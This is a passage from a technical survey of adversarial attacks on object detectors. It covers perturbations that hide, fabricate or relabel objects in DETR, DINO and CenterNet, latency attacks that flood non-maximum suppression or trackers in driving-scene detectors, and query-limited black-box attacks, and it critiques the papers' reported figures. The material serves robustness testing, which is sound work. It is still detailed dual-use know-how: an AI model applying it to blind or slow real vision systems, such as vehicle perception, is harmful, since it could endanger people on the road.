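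The positions that take over nearly always score just below the threshold. Liao and colleagues call them runner-up pixels. Their attack targets every position above a second, lower threshold, so setting that threshold to 0.20 would add both of the dog peak's neighbours. They call the attack category-wise because it attacks all the positions of one class together.

The 2020 version counts a position as successfully attacked when its highest-scoring class changes, while the 2021 version requires its score to fall below the lower threshold. The 2021 criterion suits CenterNet better because each class has its own heatmap. If a position on a dog scores 0.6 for "dog" and 0.7 for "cat", its highest-scoring class has changed, but the detector can still report a dog there.

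### Dense and sparse versions

The dense version, DCA, is a form of PGD. For each detected class $j$, it sums the cross-entropy over the targeted positions and computes the gradient $r_j$. It then rescales each gradient so that its largest entry is 1, adds the gradients, and takes a signed step:

$$G = \sum_j \frac{r_j}{\|r_j\|_\infty}, \qquad \text{step} = \frac{\epsilon}{M}\,\mathrm{sign}(G)$$

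Here $M$ is the maximum number of steps, so the total change can't exceed ε even without a projection. The rescaling prevents a class with thirty objects from outweighing a class with one.

The sparse version, SCA, tries to change as few pixels as possible. It picks the class with the highest total score and finds a dense perturbation that makes the detector get that class wrong. It treats the boundary between right and wrong answers near that point as flat, then looks for a way to reach it by changing only a few pixels. It repeats these steps until no targeted positions are left. Liao and colleagues say that SCA changes fewer than 1% of pixels, but it changes about 3.5% in two of their printed examples.

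The table gives their white-box results on CenterNet with two backbones.

| Dataset and backbone | Clean mAP | SCA | DCA | Seconds per image, SCA | Seconds per image, DCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ResNet-18 | 67 | 6 | 7 | 20.1 | 0.3 |
| VOC, DLA-34 | 77 | 11 | 5 | 91.5 | 0.7 |
| COCO, ResNet-18 | 29 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 | 1.5 |
| COCO, DLA-34 | 37 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 216.0 | 2.4 |

DCA is the better choice unless the number of changed pixels matters. It did more damage in three of the four tests and was at least 30 times faster in all of them.

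Liao and colleagues report that the perturbations also work on other detectors, including Faster R-CNN, which uses anchors. They attribute this to attacking a whole class at once, unlike DAG, which they say attacks one proposal per iteration and overfits to it. This misreads DAG, which sums the gradients of all the proposals still classified correctly. The runner-up pixels are a more plausible reason, since they make the attack cover a wider area.

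Their measure of transfer divides the relative fall in mAP on the new detector by the relative fall on the original one, so it can give a higher score to an attack that does less damage to both. An attack that removes 30% of mAP on the original and 27% on the new detector scores 0.9, while one that removes 99% and 50% scores 0.51.

### How DETR's matching affects an attack

Each of DETR's slots starts from a learned vector called a query and returns one box with a class, or "no object". *MDETR* (2021) points out that the number of queries limits how many objects the model can report. The standard COCO model has 100 queries, so a fabrication attack on it can create at most 100 boxes.

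To compute the training loss, DETR first has to decide which query is responsible for which object. Carion and colleagues define the cost of assigning object $i$ to query $j$ as

$$\mathrm{cost}(i,j) = -\hat p_j(c_i) + L_{\text{box}}(b_i,\hat b_j)$$

where $\hat p_j(c_i)$ is the query's probability for the object's class and $L_{\text{box}}$ measures the error in the box. An algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost. The loss for a matched query is the negative log-probability of the right class plus the box error. An unmatched query should answer "no object", and its loss has a tenth of the weight.

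An attacker can raise this loss with PGD, but the matching may change between steps. Suppose an image contains one dog and two queries respond to it.

| | Query 1: probability of "dog", box error | Cost | Query 2: probability of "dog", box error | Cost | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.90, 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.30, 0.20 | −0.10 | query 1 |
| After several steps | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30, 0.20 | −0.10 | query 2 |

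At first, the attack pushes query 1 away from "dog". After the match switches, it pushes query 2 away too, which is useful because query 2 could have replaced query 1. But query 1's target is now "no object", so raising its loss makes it more likely to predict an object, possibly the dog. The lower weight on unmatched queries keeps this effect small, but the attack could still waste steps going back and forth.

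Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DN-DETR*, found a similar instability in training, where a small change in the costs can greatly alter the matching. They studied changes in the model's weights, not in the image, so we can only infer that the instability affects attacks in the same way.

An attacker could keep the matching from the clean image fixed, but query 2 could then detect the object instead. A vanishing attack avoids this problem by giving the model an empty list of target objects. There is then nothing to match, so every step pushes every query towards "no object".

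### Standard attacks on DETR

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, ran attacks designed for classifiers on four versions of DETR, using only the classification part of the loss. PGD with ten steps and a limit of 10/255 lowered the ResNet-50 version's AP on COCO from 42.0 to 9.5 with a step size of 0.03, and to 7.0 with a step size of 0.1. They label the step sizes "ε", but the limit was the same in both runs. The larger step is larger than the whole allowed range, so every step moves each pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one of its limits.

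They also designed an attack for DETR. It starts with a single gradient step and then minimises the sum of the perturbation's size, a class loss and two box losses. The box losses cover the predictions after every decoder layer, as they do in DETR's training. The table compares AP under this attack and under the stronger PGD setting.

| Model | COCO: PGD | COCO: DETR-specific attack | KITTI: PGD | KITTI: DETR-specific attack |
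|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-50, finer features | 7.3 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer features | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

The new attack performed best on two of the four models on COCO and on none on KITTI, a set of driving images. Nazeri and colleagues say its perturbations are much smaller than PGD's, but they support this with example images rather than measurements. The penalty on perturbation size also leaves out the first step, because it measures the distance from the image after that step.

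The finding that FGSM transfers best from DETR to Faster R-CNN is based on the ratio of Faster R-CNN's drop to DETR's. For perturbations built on the ResNet-50 model, this ratio was 67% under FGSM and 55% under PGD. But PGD hurt DETR far more, so Faster R-CNN lost about 17.8 points under PGD, roughly twice the 8.5 or so it lost under FGSM.

### AFOG: learning where to put the perturbation

Yahn and colleagues designed AFOG to work on any detector whose gradients the attacker can compute. It multiplies the perturbation $P$ by a map $A$ that has one weight for each pixel value:

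$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}(x + A \odot P)$$

AFOG's attention map $A$ is separate from the detector's own attention. Every weight in $A$ starts at 1, and the perturbation $P$ starts as random noise within the budget. At each of ten steps, AFOG runs the detector and sums its box and class losses, computed against the original detections. It then updates $P$ with a signed gradient step, as in PGD, and $A$ with a step of 0.1 along its normalised gradient.

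The chain rule shows what the map learns. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed image, then, ignoring the clipping,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = P \odot g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = A \odot g$$

A weight grows where the current perturbation already raises the loss and shrinks where it lowers the loss. As long as the weights stay positive, they don't affect the direction in which $P$ moves. A weight of 1.5 would raise a perturbation of 8 grey levels to 12, but the projection still clips it back to 8.

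The map usually highlighted the main objects first and then spread, sometimes to unexpected places such as the sky above a boat. But the changes to the image were only mildly concentrated. On DETR with ResNet-50, AFOG changed 97% of the pixels, by an average of 4.4 of the 8 grey levels allowed.

The map's contribution is also modest. It improved the attack by 15.1% on average across the models and by 30.6% at most. The largest gain was on a detector with the InternImage backbone, where AFOG reduced mAP from 56.9 to 7.3. The same attack without the map would have left an mAP of about 10, so ordinary PGD on the full detection loss caused nearly all of the drop.

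(Anyone who reimplements AFOG should check the sign of the updates. The paper's equations add the gradient, while its pseudocode subtracts it. The loss on the original detections has to rise.)

### Vanishing and fabrication with AFOG

AFOG-V, the vanishing mode, lowers the loss for an empty list of objects, much as TOG does. AFOG-F, the fabrication mode, treats all the detector's predictions on the clean image as true objects with a confidence of 1, including those the detector would normally discard as too weak. Lowering the loss for these objects strengthens the weak predictions until they appear as phantom boxes.

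The table gives mAP on COCO with an attack budget of 8/255 and ten steps. DINO is a successor to DETR that works with many backbones. The attack in the last column, from *Corrupting Attention*, targets the detector's attention.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F | Attack on attention (dispersion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 0.93 |
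| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 | – |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | – |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | – |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | – |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 4.12 |
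| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 11.56 |

The vanishing mode lowered mAP more than general AFOG did on 11 of the 12 detectors. One reason could be the changing matches, which affect only the general attack.

Under AFOG's vanishing mode, DETA and AlignDETR are about as weak as the other detectors, but they appear much more robust when tested only with general AFOG. Both differ from DETR in how training assigns predictions to objects, which probably makes their loss harder to raise but doesn't make the models more robust.

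The AFOG-F column does not reliably show how many phantom boxes appeared, because low-ranked false boxes hardly affect mAP. In the example images, AFOG-F created many phantoms but left some true detections in place, including a person at the centre of one picture. General AFOG produced a mixture of missed, false and misplaced boxes. Its failures were most often on the main subject of the image. In one failure, the map had concentrated on a distant person, and the attack created many false detections there.

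AFOG also works on convolutional detectors, but it has no clear advantage over TOG there. The table gives mAP on VOC at the same budget.

| Detector | Clean | TOG | AFOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 2.28 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.64 | 2.38 |

(The paper's text gives 2.62 for YOLOv3 and 2.07 for Faster R-CNN, which doesn't change the ranking.)

The claim that AFOG beats earlier attacks by up to 83% comes from the Swin-L detector, where the next-best attack left an mAP of 42.3. But that attack built its perturbations on a different model, so the comparison mostly shows the advantage of having the target detector's gradients.

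On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, attacking a small DETR took 1.45 seconds per image, while attacking EVA, which has over a billion parameters, took 54 seconds.

### Attacking the attention itself

A transformer detector's encoder divides the image's features into tokens, one for each position on a grid. For each token, it computes a score for every token in the image. Softmax turns these scores into weights, which determine how much information the token takes from each token. Yahn and colleagues noticed that the AFOG attack disrupted this weighting. After eight steps, a point on an elephant no longer took information from the rest of the elephant.

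*Corrupting Attention*, from August 2026, aims to cause this breakdown. The attack runs the detector on the clean image, picks the tokens inside boxes that score above 0.5, and creates a corrupted version of each token's row of attention scores. PGD then changes the image to minimise the squared difference between the actual and corrupted rows in the last encoder layer. The attack uses no detection loss.

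The paper tests four kinds of corruption. The table shows each one applied to an invented row with four scores and lists the resulting mAP on two real detectors.

| Corruption | Scores | Attention weights | DETR, ResNet-50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Dispersion: make all scores equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
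| Re-ranking: reverse the order | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression: favour only the lowest | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation: shuffle | 1, 4, 0, 2 | 0.04, 0.83, 0.02, 0.11 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

Random noise of the same size left mAP at 39.9 and 56.2.

Dispersion was the best choice for DETR but only third best for DINO, probably because DINO uses deformable attention, in which each token attends to a few learned locations instead of the whole image. Equal attention weights in DETR blend the object with the rest of the image, whereas in DINO they blend only those few locations, many of which may lie on the object.

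The attack has to target the scores before softmax. Applying dispersion to the weights after softmax left DETR at 7.96 instead of 0.97. A weight of 0.02 changes by only about 0.02 for each unit change in its score, so the gradient almost disappears. Targeting all six encoder layers was no better than targeting only the last one.

*Corrupting Attention* reports better results than AFOG on seven of eight detectors, but it compares its attacks only with general AFOG. AFOG-V, the vanishing attack, left a lower mAP than dispersion on all six DINO models that both papers tested. Dispersion is clearly stronger only on the two original DETR models. On DINO with Swin-L, re-ranking left an mAP of 1.44, compared with 2.4 for AFOG-V, so a tester should try several corruptions as well as AFOG-V.

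The paper concludes that the weakness is in the attention. Its experiments don't show this, because the perturbation can change the attention scores only by changing the backbone's features, which the later layers also use. A cleaner test would leave the image unchanged and replace the attention weights inside the network. If mAP then fell just as far, that would show that the attention is the cause.

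Other attacks on attention use a visible patch that draws the model's attention to itself. One patch can't attract every token in a model with deformable attention, so *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam et al., 2025) uses one patch to redirect attention to a second. This attack reduced AP on COCO to zero.

### Detectors that take a text query

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World detect objects that the user names in text. Both turn each candidate region and each word or phrase into a vector, and report a box when the two vectors are similar enough. An attacker can also target this link between words and regions.

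The same perturbation can mislabel an object or make it vanish, depending on the user's query. Suppose a region has a similarity of 0.60 to "dog", 0.55 to "puppy" and 0.30 to "cat", and the threshold is 0.35. Lowering the "dog" similarity below 0.35 hides the dog from a user who typed "dog", but a user who typed "puppy" may still get the box. Moving the region's embedding towards "cat" would mislabel the dog if the user had asked for both animals, but would make it vanish if they had asked only for dogs.

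An attacker who doesn't know the query can train the perturbation on many phrases, or push the region's vector away from its clean value without using any phrase. AdvPCS succeeded against SAM 3, which also accepts text, and this suggests that training on several prompts can work. But SAM 3 outputs masks and has a different scoring rule, so the result may not hold for these detectors.

Grounding DINO uses the text to choose the image positions where its queries start. An attack could try to keep an object's positions from being chosen, but it would face the same obstacle as R-AP: the model takes the highest-ranked positions, however low their scores are. YOLO-World can store the vectors for a fixed list of classes in advance. It then works as an ordinary one-stage detector, and a tester can attack its class loss directly.

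A test of either model should include synonyms and broader terms, such as "animal" for a dog. Otherwise, an attack that only stops the model from matching the object to one word will seem to have hidden the object entirely.

### Are these designs harder to attack?

When the attacker knows the gradients, these detectors are not much harder to attack than detectors with anchor boxes, if at all. At a perturbation size of about 8/255, the best attacks left DETR with 2% of its clean mAP and DINO (with a Swin-L backbone) with 3%. Among detectors with anchor boxes, TOG's vanishing attack left YOLOv3 with 1% on COCO, and NumbOD left Faster R-CNN with 1%. These gaps are too small to rank the designs, especially since the attacks and the definitions of mAP differ.

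EVA kept the most accuracy, 7% under AFOG-V. It is also by far the largest model, and ten attack steps may be too few for it. A longer attack would show whether its size helps.

A budget of 8/255 is also too large to reveal moderate differences between models, because every model fails almost completely. Smaller budgets would be more informative, although DETR does badly at those too. According to *Corrupting Attention*, its attack still left the ResNet-50 model with an mAP below 4.1 at a budget of 2/255.

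Transformer detectors appear robust largely because they have been tested with attacks built on other models. Winter and colleagues found that such attacks transfer poorly to them, but an attacker who has the model's weights can build the attack on the detector itself.

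## Exploiting the step that removes duplicate boxes

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes duplicate boxes using a fixed rule with no trained weights, but an attacker can change its result by changing the boxes' scores, sizes and positions. An attack can make NMS keep boxes it should delete or delete the correct one. It can also send NMS so many boxes that the detector misses its deadline.

### The algorithm, with numbers

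NMS takes the detector's candidate boxes and works through four steps:

1. Discard every box whose score is below the confidence threshold (0.25 by default in YOLOv5).
2. Sort the remaining boxes by score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring box and delete every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds the NMS threshold (0.45 by default in YOLOv5).
4. Repeat step 3 with the highest-scoring box left, until none remain.

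Suppose three overlapping "dog" boxes of 100 × 100 pixels lie in a horizontal row. Box A scores 0.9, box B is 20 pixels to the right of A and scores 0.8, and box C is 50 pixels to the right of A and scores 0.7. NMS keeps A and deletes B, because their IoU is 0.67. C survives because its IoU with A is only 0.33. C overlaps B more, with an IoU of 0.54, but B has already been deleted and so can't delete C. If an attack raised B's score to 0.95, B would delete both A and C.

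The size of the boxes matters as much as their order. If A and B shrink to 30 × 30 pixels around the same centres, they share 300 pixels and together cover 1,500, so their IoU falls to 0.2 and both survive. Any two equal square boxes with centres 20 pixels apart would both survive if they were less than about 53 pixels wide.

### Daedalus: shrink the boxes until none overlap

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, built an attack on this effect. Its loss averages two terms over the boxes of each attacked class:

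$$f_3 = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\; \underset{i\,\in\,\lambda}{\mathbb{E}}\left[(s_i-1)^2+\left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2\right]$$

Here Λ is the set of attacked classes, $s_i$ is a box's score, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. Lowering the first term pushes every score towards 1, so the boxes pass the confidence threshold, and lowering the second shrinks the boxes.

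The two terms have very different sizes. In a 416 × 416 image, a 100 × 100 box with a score of 0.1 contributes 0.81 to the first term and 0.003 to the second. Minimizing the loss therefore mostly raises scores, and it strongly favors shrinking only the large boxes.

Wang and colleagues also tried two more direct losses. The table compares all three on ten COCO images. The setting γ, which they call confidence, is the fraction by which the loss must fall before an attack counts as successful.

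| Lowered along with the score term | Time per image | Success, γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU of every pair of boxes | 2,376 s | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Box area and closeness of centres | 1,549 s | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Box area only | 1,337 s | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The success rates are only roughly comparable, because halving one loss is not equivalent to halving another. The area-only loss was also the fastest, and the paper used it for everything else.

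The attack has an L2 version, which minimises the size of the perturbation together with the loss, and an L0 version, which changes only the pixels with the largest gradients at each step. On YOLOv3, both versions made at least 90% of the reported boxes false even at γ = 0.1, and up to 99.9% at higher values. Clean mAP was between 45% and 59%, depending on the evaluation settings. The attack reduced it to at most 17.8%, and to 0 once γ exceeded 0.2.

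Higher γ settings therefore add little damage but need far larger perturbations. The average distortion for the L2 version was 131 at γ = 0.1, 345 at 0.5 and 14,391 at 0.9. Wang and colleagues give no unit. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the largest possible L2 norm for this image size is about 720, well below 14,391, so these may be squared norms. If so, the root-mean-square change was about 4 grey levels at γ = 0.1 and 42 at 0.9.

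Replacing NMS with soft-NMS did not stop the attack. Soft-NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, so it has no effect on boxes that don't overlap. Against a YOLOv3 with soft-NMS, all the boxes were false at every L0 setting and at every L2 setting above γ = 0.2.

### ShiftAttack: let a bad box delete the good one

ShiftAttack (2024) raises the scores of badly placed boxes, so NMS keeps one of them and deletes the well-placed box. This exploits the assumption that the highest-scoring box is also the best placed.

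That assumption often fails even without an attack. *What's in the Black Box?* lists this failure among the causes of missed objects, and *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection* (2018) found that standard NMS deleted more than half of the boxes whose IoU with the true object was above 0.9. Some of the deleted boxes presumably duplicated another good box, so not every deletion caused a missed object.

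Suppose one 100 × 100 box fits a dog exactly and scores 0.80, and a second box of the same size, 35 pixels to the right, scores 0.60. Their IoU is 0.48. If the attack raises the second score to 0.81 without lowering the first, NMS with a threshold of 0.45 deletes the exact box. The remaining box has an IoU of 0.48 with the dog, so at the usual evaluation threshold of 0.5, the box counts as a false positive and the dog as missed.

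NMS limits how far this can move a box. In the example, an offset of 38 pixels or more brings the IoU below 0.45, and the exact box survives. Only offsets of 34 to 37 pixels both delete the exact box and leave a replacement that fails the 0.5 IoU test. With an NMS threshold of 0.7, the replacement can be at most 17 pixels off, and a box that far off still counts as correct at 0.5 but not at 0.75. A tester should therefore look for this damage in the COCO average, which includes stricter IoU thresholds. To move a box further, the attacker would also have to push the exact box's score below the confidence threshold.

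### Why more boxes take more time

If no box deletes another, NMS compares every pair. For n boxes that is n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200. The worst case is therefore quadratic, not factorial as *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes it, because the total is the sum of the comparisons in each round, not their product.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, confirmed the quadratic growth by timing NMS on artificial boxes. Below a certain number of boxes, fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes. Above it, they model the time as

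$$T = s\left(|C|^2 + |B|\,|C|\right)$$

where |C| is the number of boxes that enter NMS, |B| is the number that leave it, and s depends on the hardware. Since |B| can't exceed |C|, making every box survive at most doubles the time. Sending in ten times as many boxes multiplies it by about a hundred.

### Phantom Sponges: one perturbation that floods NMS

The loss that Shapira and colleagues use to build their universal perturbation is a weighted sum of three parts:

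- **Number of boxes:** for each candidate below the confidence threshold, the gap between its score for a chosen class (usually "car") and the threshold. A candidate that passes the threshold adds nothing more, so the attack moves on to others.
- **Box area:** the average area of the boxes that enter NMS.
- **Lost objects:** 1 minus the best IoU between each original detection and any box in the new output.

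Choosing one class matters when NMS processes each class separately, because it then never compares boxes of different classes. The last part of the loss keeps the true detections, which makes the attack harder to notice. In driving scenes, this led the attack to place its phantoms at the sides of the image, where there are usually fewer objects.

They trained the pattern on 1,500 driving images from BDD and tested it on 500 others, using the small YOLOv5s detector and a Quadro T1000 graphics card. The budget ε limits the pattern's L2 norm.

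| Perturbation | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| ε = 30, with weight on keeping objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| ε = 70, no weight on keeping objects | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The number of possible comparisons rose about 58,000-fold between the first and last rows, but the time rose only 17-fold, because a graphics card does many comparisons at once and the clean time is mostly overhead.

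The attack's two main results come from different perturbations. One kept 77% of the objects and raised the total time per image by 45%. The other, which was stronger, cut the frame rate in a video test from about 40 frames per second to 16, but on BDD it had lost more than 80% of the original objects. Shapira and colleagues call the video result a 251% increase. The processing time rose from 12.3 to 31 seconds, which is 2.5 times the clean time, or an increase of about 150%.

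The pattern is also specific to the model it was trained on. When the YOLOv5s pattern was applied to YOLOv3, an average of only 10 boxes reached NMS and about 10% of the original objects remained, so the pattern hid objects instead of slowing the detector. A pattern trained on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 together sent at least 11,800 boxes to NMS on each model.

### Overload: concentrate on the number of boxes

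Because the number of surviving boxes matters so little, Chen and colleagues dropped the terms for area and overlap, so Overload only raises confidence scores. It computes a separate perturbation for each image. It also uses a technique called spatial attention, which divides the image into a grid and reduces the step size in cells that are already full of boxes or where no more will appear.

The main tests used 1,000 COCO images and an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for devices such as robots. At 640 × 640 pixels, YOLOv5 can produce at most 25,200 candidate boxes. For the median attacked image, YOLOv5s sent 24,000 boxes to NMS and took 217.8 ms, compared with 16.4 ms for the median clean image. The smaller YOLOv5n slowed from 11.5 to 128.9 ms.

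They then timed YOLOv5s in a continuous pipeline on four devices.

| Device | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms |
| A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms |

A data-centre card such as the A100 limits the slowdown, but 54 ms per image is still too slow for video at 30 frames per second. On the Jetson, attacking a quarter of the images cut the average rate from 43.5 to 12.3 frames per second.

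To check that surviving boxes hardly affect the running time, Chen and colleagues set the NMS threshold to delete either nearly all boxes or none. On YOLOv5s, the median time was 200 ms with nearly all boxes deleted and 245 ms with none deleted, as their formula would suggest. On the smaller YOLOv5n, the times were 52 and 139 ms, a larger gap than the formula allows, and an intermediate threshold gave 61 ms. The YOLOv5n timings therefore don't settle whether surviving boxes affect the running time.

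### Do the delays survive a cap and faster code?

Later attacks made the same trade between delay and stealth. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Groundswell raised the total time for YOLOv5s from 15.2 to 41.4 ms when it kept 18% of the original detections, but only to 24.0 ms when it kept 64%. Only the 41.4 ms result exceeds the 30 ms limit that Groundswell's designers set for automated driving.

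The main challenge to this line of work is *Latency NMS Attacks*, in which Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and a successor to Phantom Sponges on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and the universal patterns stopped working on a different dataset, even when both datasets showed driving scenes. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that downstream tasks can tolerate the delays.

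That conclusion depends on the deadline. They timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and calculated that, with NMS running on a graphics card, no attack could produce enough boxes to miss deadlines of 100 to 500 ms. A detector slowed from 25 to 62 ms, as in the Phantom Sponges video test, would meet a 100 ms deadline but miss one of 33 ms. The calculation also conflicts with the 230 ms that Chen and colleagues measured on the Jetson NX, unless different hardware or NMS code explains the gap.

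The detector's design also limits how much delay an attack can cause. YOLOv5 passes at most about 25,000 candidates to NMS and YOLOv8 about 8,000, so the maximum number of comparisons is ten times lower for YOLOv8. When NMS ran on an ordinary processor, attacks could cause delays of 2 seconds on YOLOv5 but less than 500 ms on YOLOv8.

A cap on the number of boxes helps only if it is applied before NMS. In the widely used Ultralytics code for YOLO, `max_nms` limits the boxes that enter NMS, but its default of 30,000 is more than either model can produce. A second setting, `max_det`, limits the boxes that leave NMS and defaults to 300. Lowering `max_det` to 10 cut the output under all four attacks to between 6 and 8 boxes, which Monteuuis and colleagues count as a successful defence. Gu and colleagues point out that NMS has already finished by then, so the smaller output does not show whether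 NMS ran any faster.

Lowering `max_nms` to 1,000 would reduce the comparisons for 24,000 boxes from 288 million to about 500,000. But the code would keep only the 1,000 highest-scoring boxes, so phantom boxes that outscore a pedestrian's box could displace it, causing the detector to miss the pedestrian instead of slowing down. A time limit could also help the attacker, since Shapira and colleagues note that interrupting the detector causes the disruption the attacker wanted.

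*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead retrains the detector so that fewer phantom boxes reach NMS. It generates training attacks with the objectness loss and gives extra weight to the background, where phantoms appear first. Retraining raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX.

They also work out how many boxes a given device can process without falling behind. At 30 frames per second, a detector has 33.3 ms per image. In the Phantom Sponges video test, everything except NMS took about 21.7 ms, which leaves 11.6 ms for NMS. Since 9,000 boxes took 13 ms on that card, its limit is slightly below 9,000. Faster cards raise the limit, but Wang and colleagues found that on desktop cards most of the delay comes from moving data between the graphics card and the main processor, so extra computing power alone doesn't remove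 it.

### Detectors that need no NMS

DETR learns to avoid duplicates in training, and CenterNet keeps only local peaks, so neither has a step that these attacks can slow down. Nor do YOLOv10 and YOLO26, which keep YOLO's dense grid of candidates but learn to give only one of them a high score for each object. All four models remain vulnerable to attacks that hide, add or relabel objects.

Phantom boxes can still slow the steps after the detector. A driving system usually passes them to a tracker, which compares each new box with every object it is already following. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) attacks this step. Its loss rewards more boxes above the confidence threshold and more distance between them, because phantoms that are far apart become separate tracks.

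They tested universal perturbations with a budget of 8/255 on KITTI driving videos, using a Jetson AGX Orin and the tracker ByteTrack. RT-DETR, a faster variant of DETR, has 300 prediction slots.

| Detector | Boxes per frame | Tracker time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-n | 6.0 to 9.1 | 2.35 to 2.93 ms | 1.11 times |
| YOLOv10-n | 5.9 to 14.2 | 2.26 to 3.60 ms | 1.24 times |
| RT-DETR-l | 22.8 to 65.4 | 3.06 to 6.80 ms | 1.22 times |

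The detectors' own speed stayed within 1% of normal. The delays were small, and in a separate run at this budget ByteTrack missed no 33 ms deadlines. At 32/255, YOLOv10-n with another tracker, OC-SORT, took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline, but a perturbation of that size is much easier to see.

Passing only the ten highest-scoring boxes from the detector to the tracker reduces the slowdown, but it also discards boxes on clean images. This cap cut RT-DETR's slowdown from 8% to 1% and discarded 58% of its boxes on clean images. For YOLO26-n, it cut the slowdown from 17% to 10% and discarded 5% of the clean boxes.

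A cap on the number of boxes per frame also doesn't fully limit the tracker's work, because trackers keep unmatched objects in memory for a while. With 300 boxes per frame and a memory of 30 frames, up to 9,000 false tracks could build up. In a test on a Jetson AGX Orin, SlowTrack, an earlier attack on detectors with NMS, raised the average number of stored tracks from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 ms. Testers should therefore time the whole system over many consecutive frames, and record the number of boxes entering NMS and the number of stored tracks along with the delay.

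## Attacking a model whose gradients are hidden

Most of the attacks described so far use the gradients of the model they attack. Someone attacking an online service or a closed product can't compute these gradients, but can craft the image on surrogate models and transfer it to the target, or query the target repeatedly and change the image according to the answers. One system may return only boxes and labels, while another may add confidence scores. Some attacks also need the value of the target's loss.

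### CAA: false labels that fit together

Detectors use the rest of the scene to judge each object, so a lone false label may not survive on an unfamiliar model. CAA, by Cai and colleagues, therefore changes other objects in the image to make the false label more plausible. Suppose the attacker wants a bird to become a table:

1. From a set of ordinary images, count how often each pair of classes appears together, and record their typical distances and sizes. In the paper's example, the entry for "chair" in the row for "table" is 0.46.
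2. Build a perturbation on the surrogates (Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3) that changes only the bird, using TOG's method for forcing a chosen list of objects.
3. Show the image to the target and stop if it reports a table there.
4. Otherwise, add a "helper" object. Draw its label at random from the row for "table", which will often give "chair", and assign it to another object in the image, such as a second bird. If no objects are left, add a phantom chair of average size at the average distance.
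5. Rebuild the perturbation and test again, with up to five helpers.

CAA makes at most six queries and uses the answers only to decide when to stop. The attacker doesn't need the target's training images, because the co-occurrence tables from VOC and COCO are very similar (the average correlation between matching rows is 0.90).

The table gives the average success rate on six unseen detectors, calculated from the paper's results on VOC.

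| Attack | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim object only | 17.6% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Helpers with random labels and positions | 26.7% | 40.3% | 45.8% |
| CAA | 29.2% | 45.7% | 51.0% |

Random helpers account for at least two-thirds of CAA's improvement, so plausible context matters less than the attack's name suggests. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts, since CAA succeeds if any of its perturbations works and the paper doesn't report whether the attack without helpers also got several attempts.

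*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) presents an attack that uses no queries. At ε = 30, its best version succeeded on 44% to 52% of images on three unseen detectors. A few-query attack succeeded on 29% to 33% without queries and 50% to 59% after three queries.

### OSFD: distort the features

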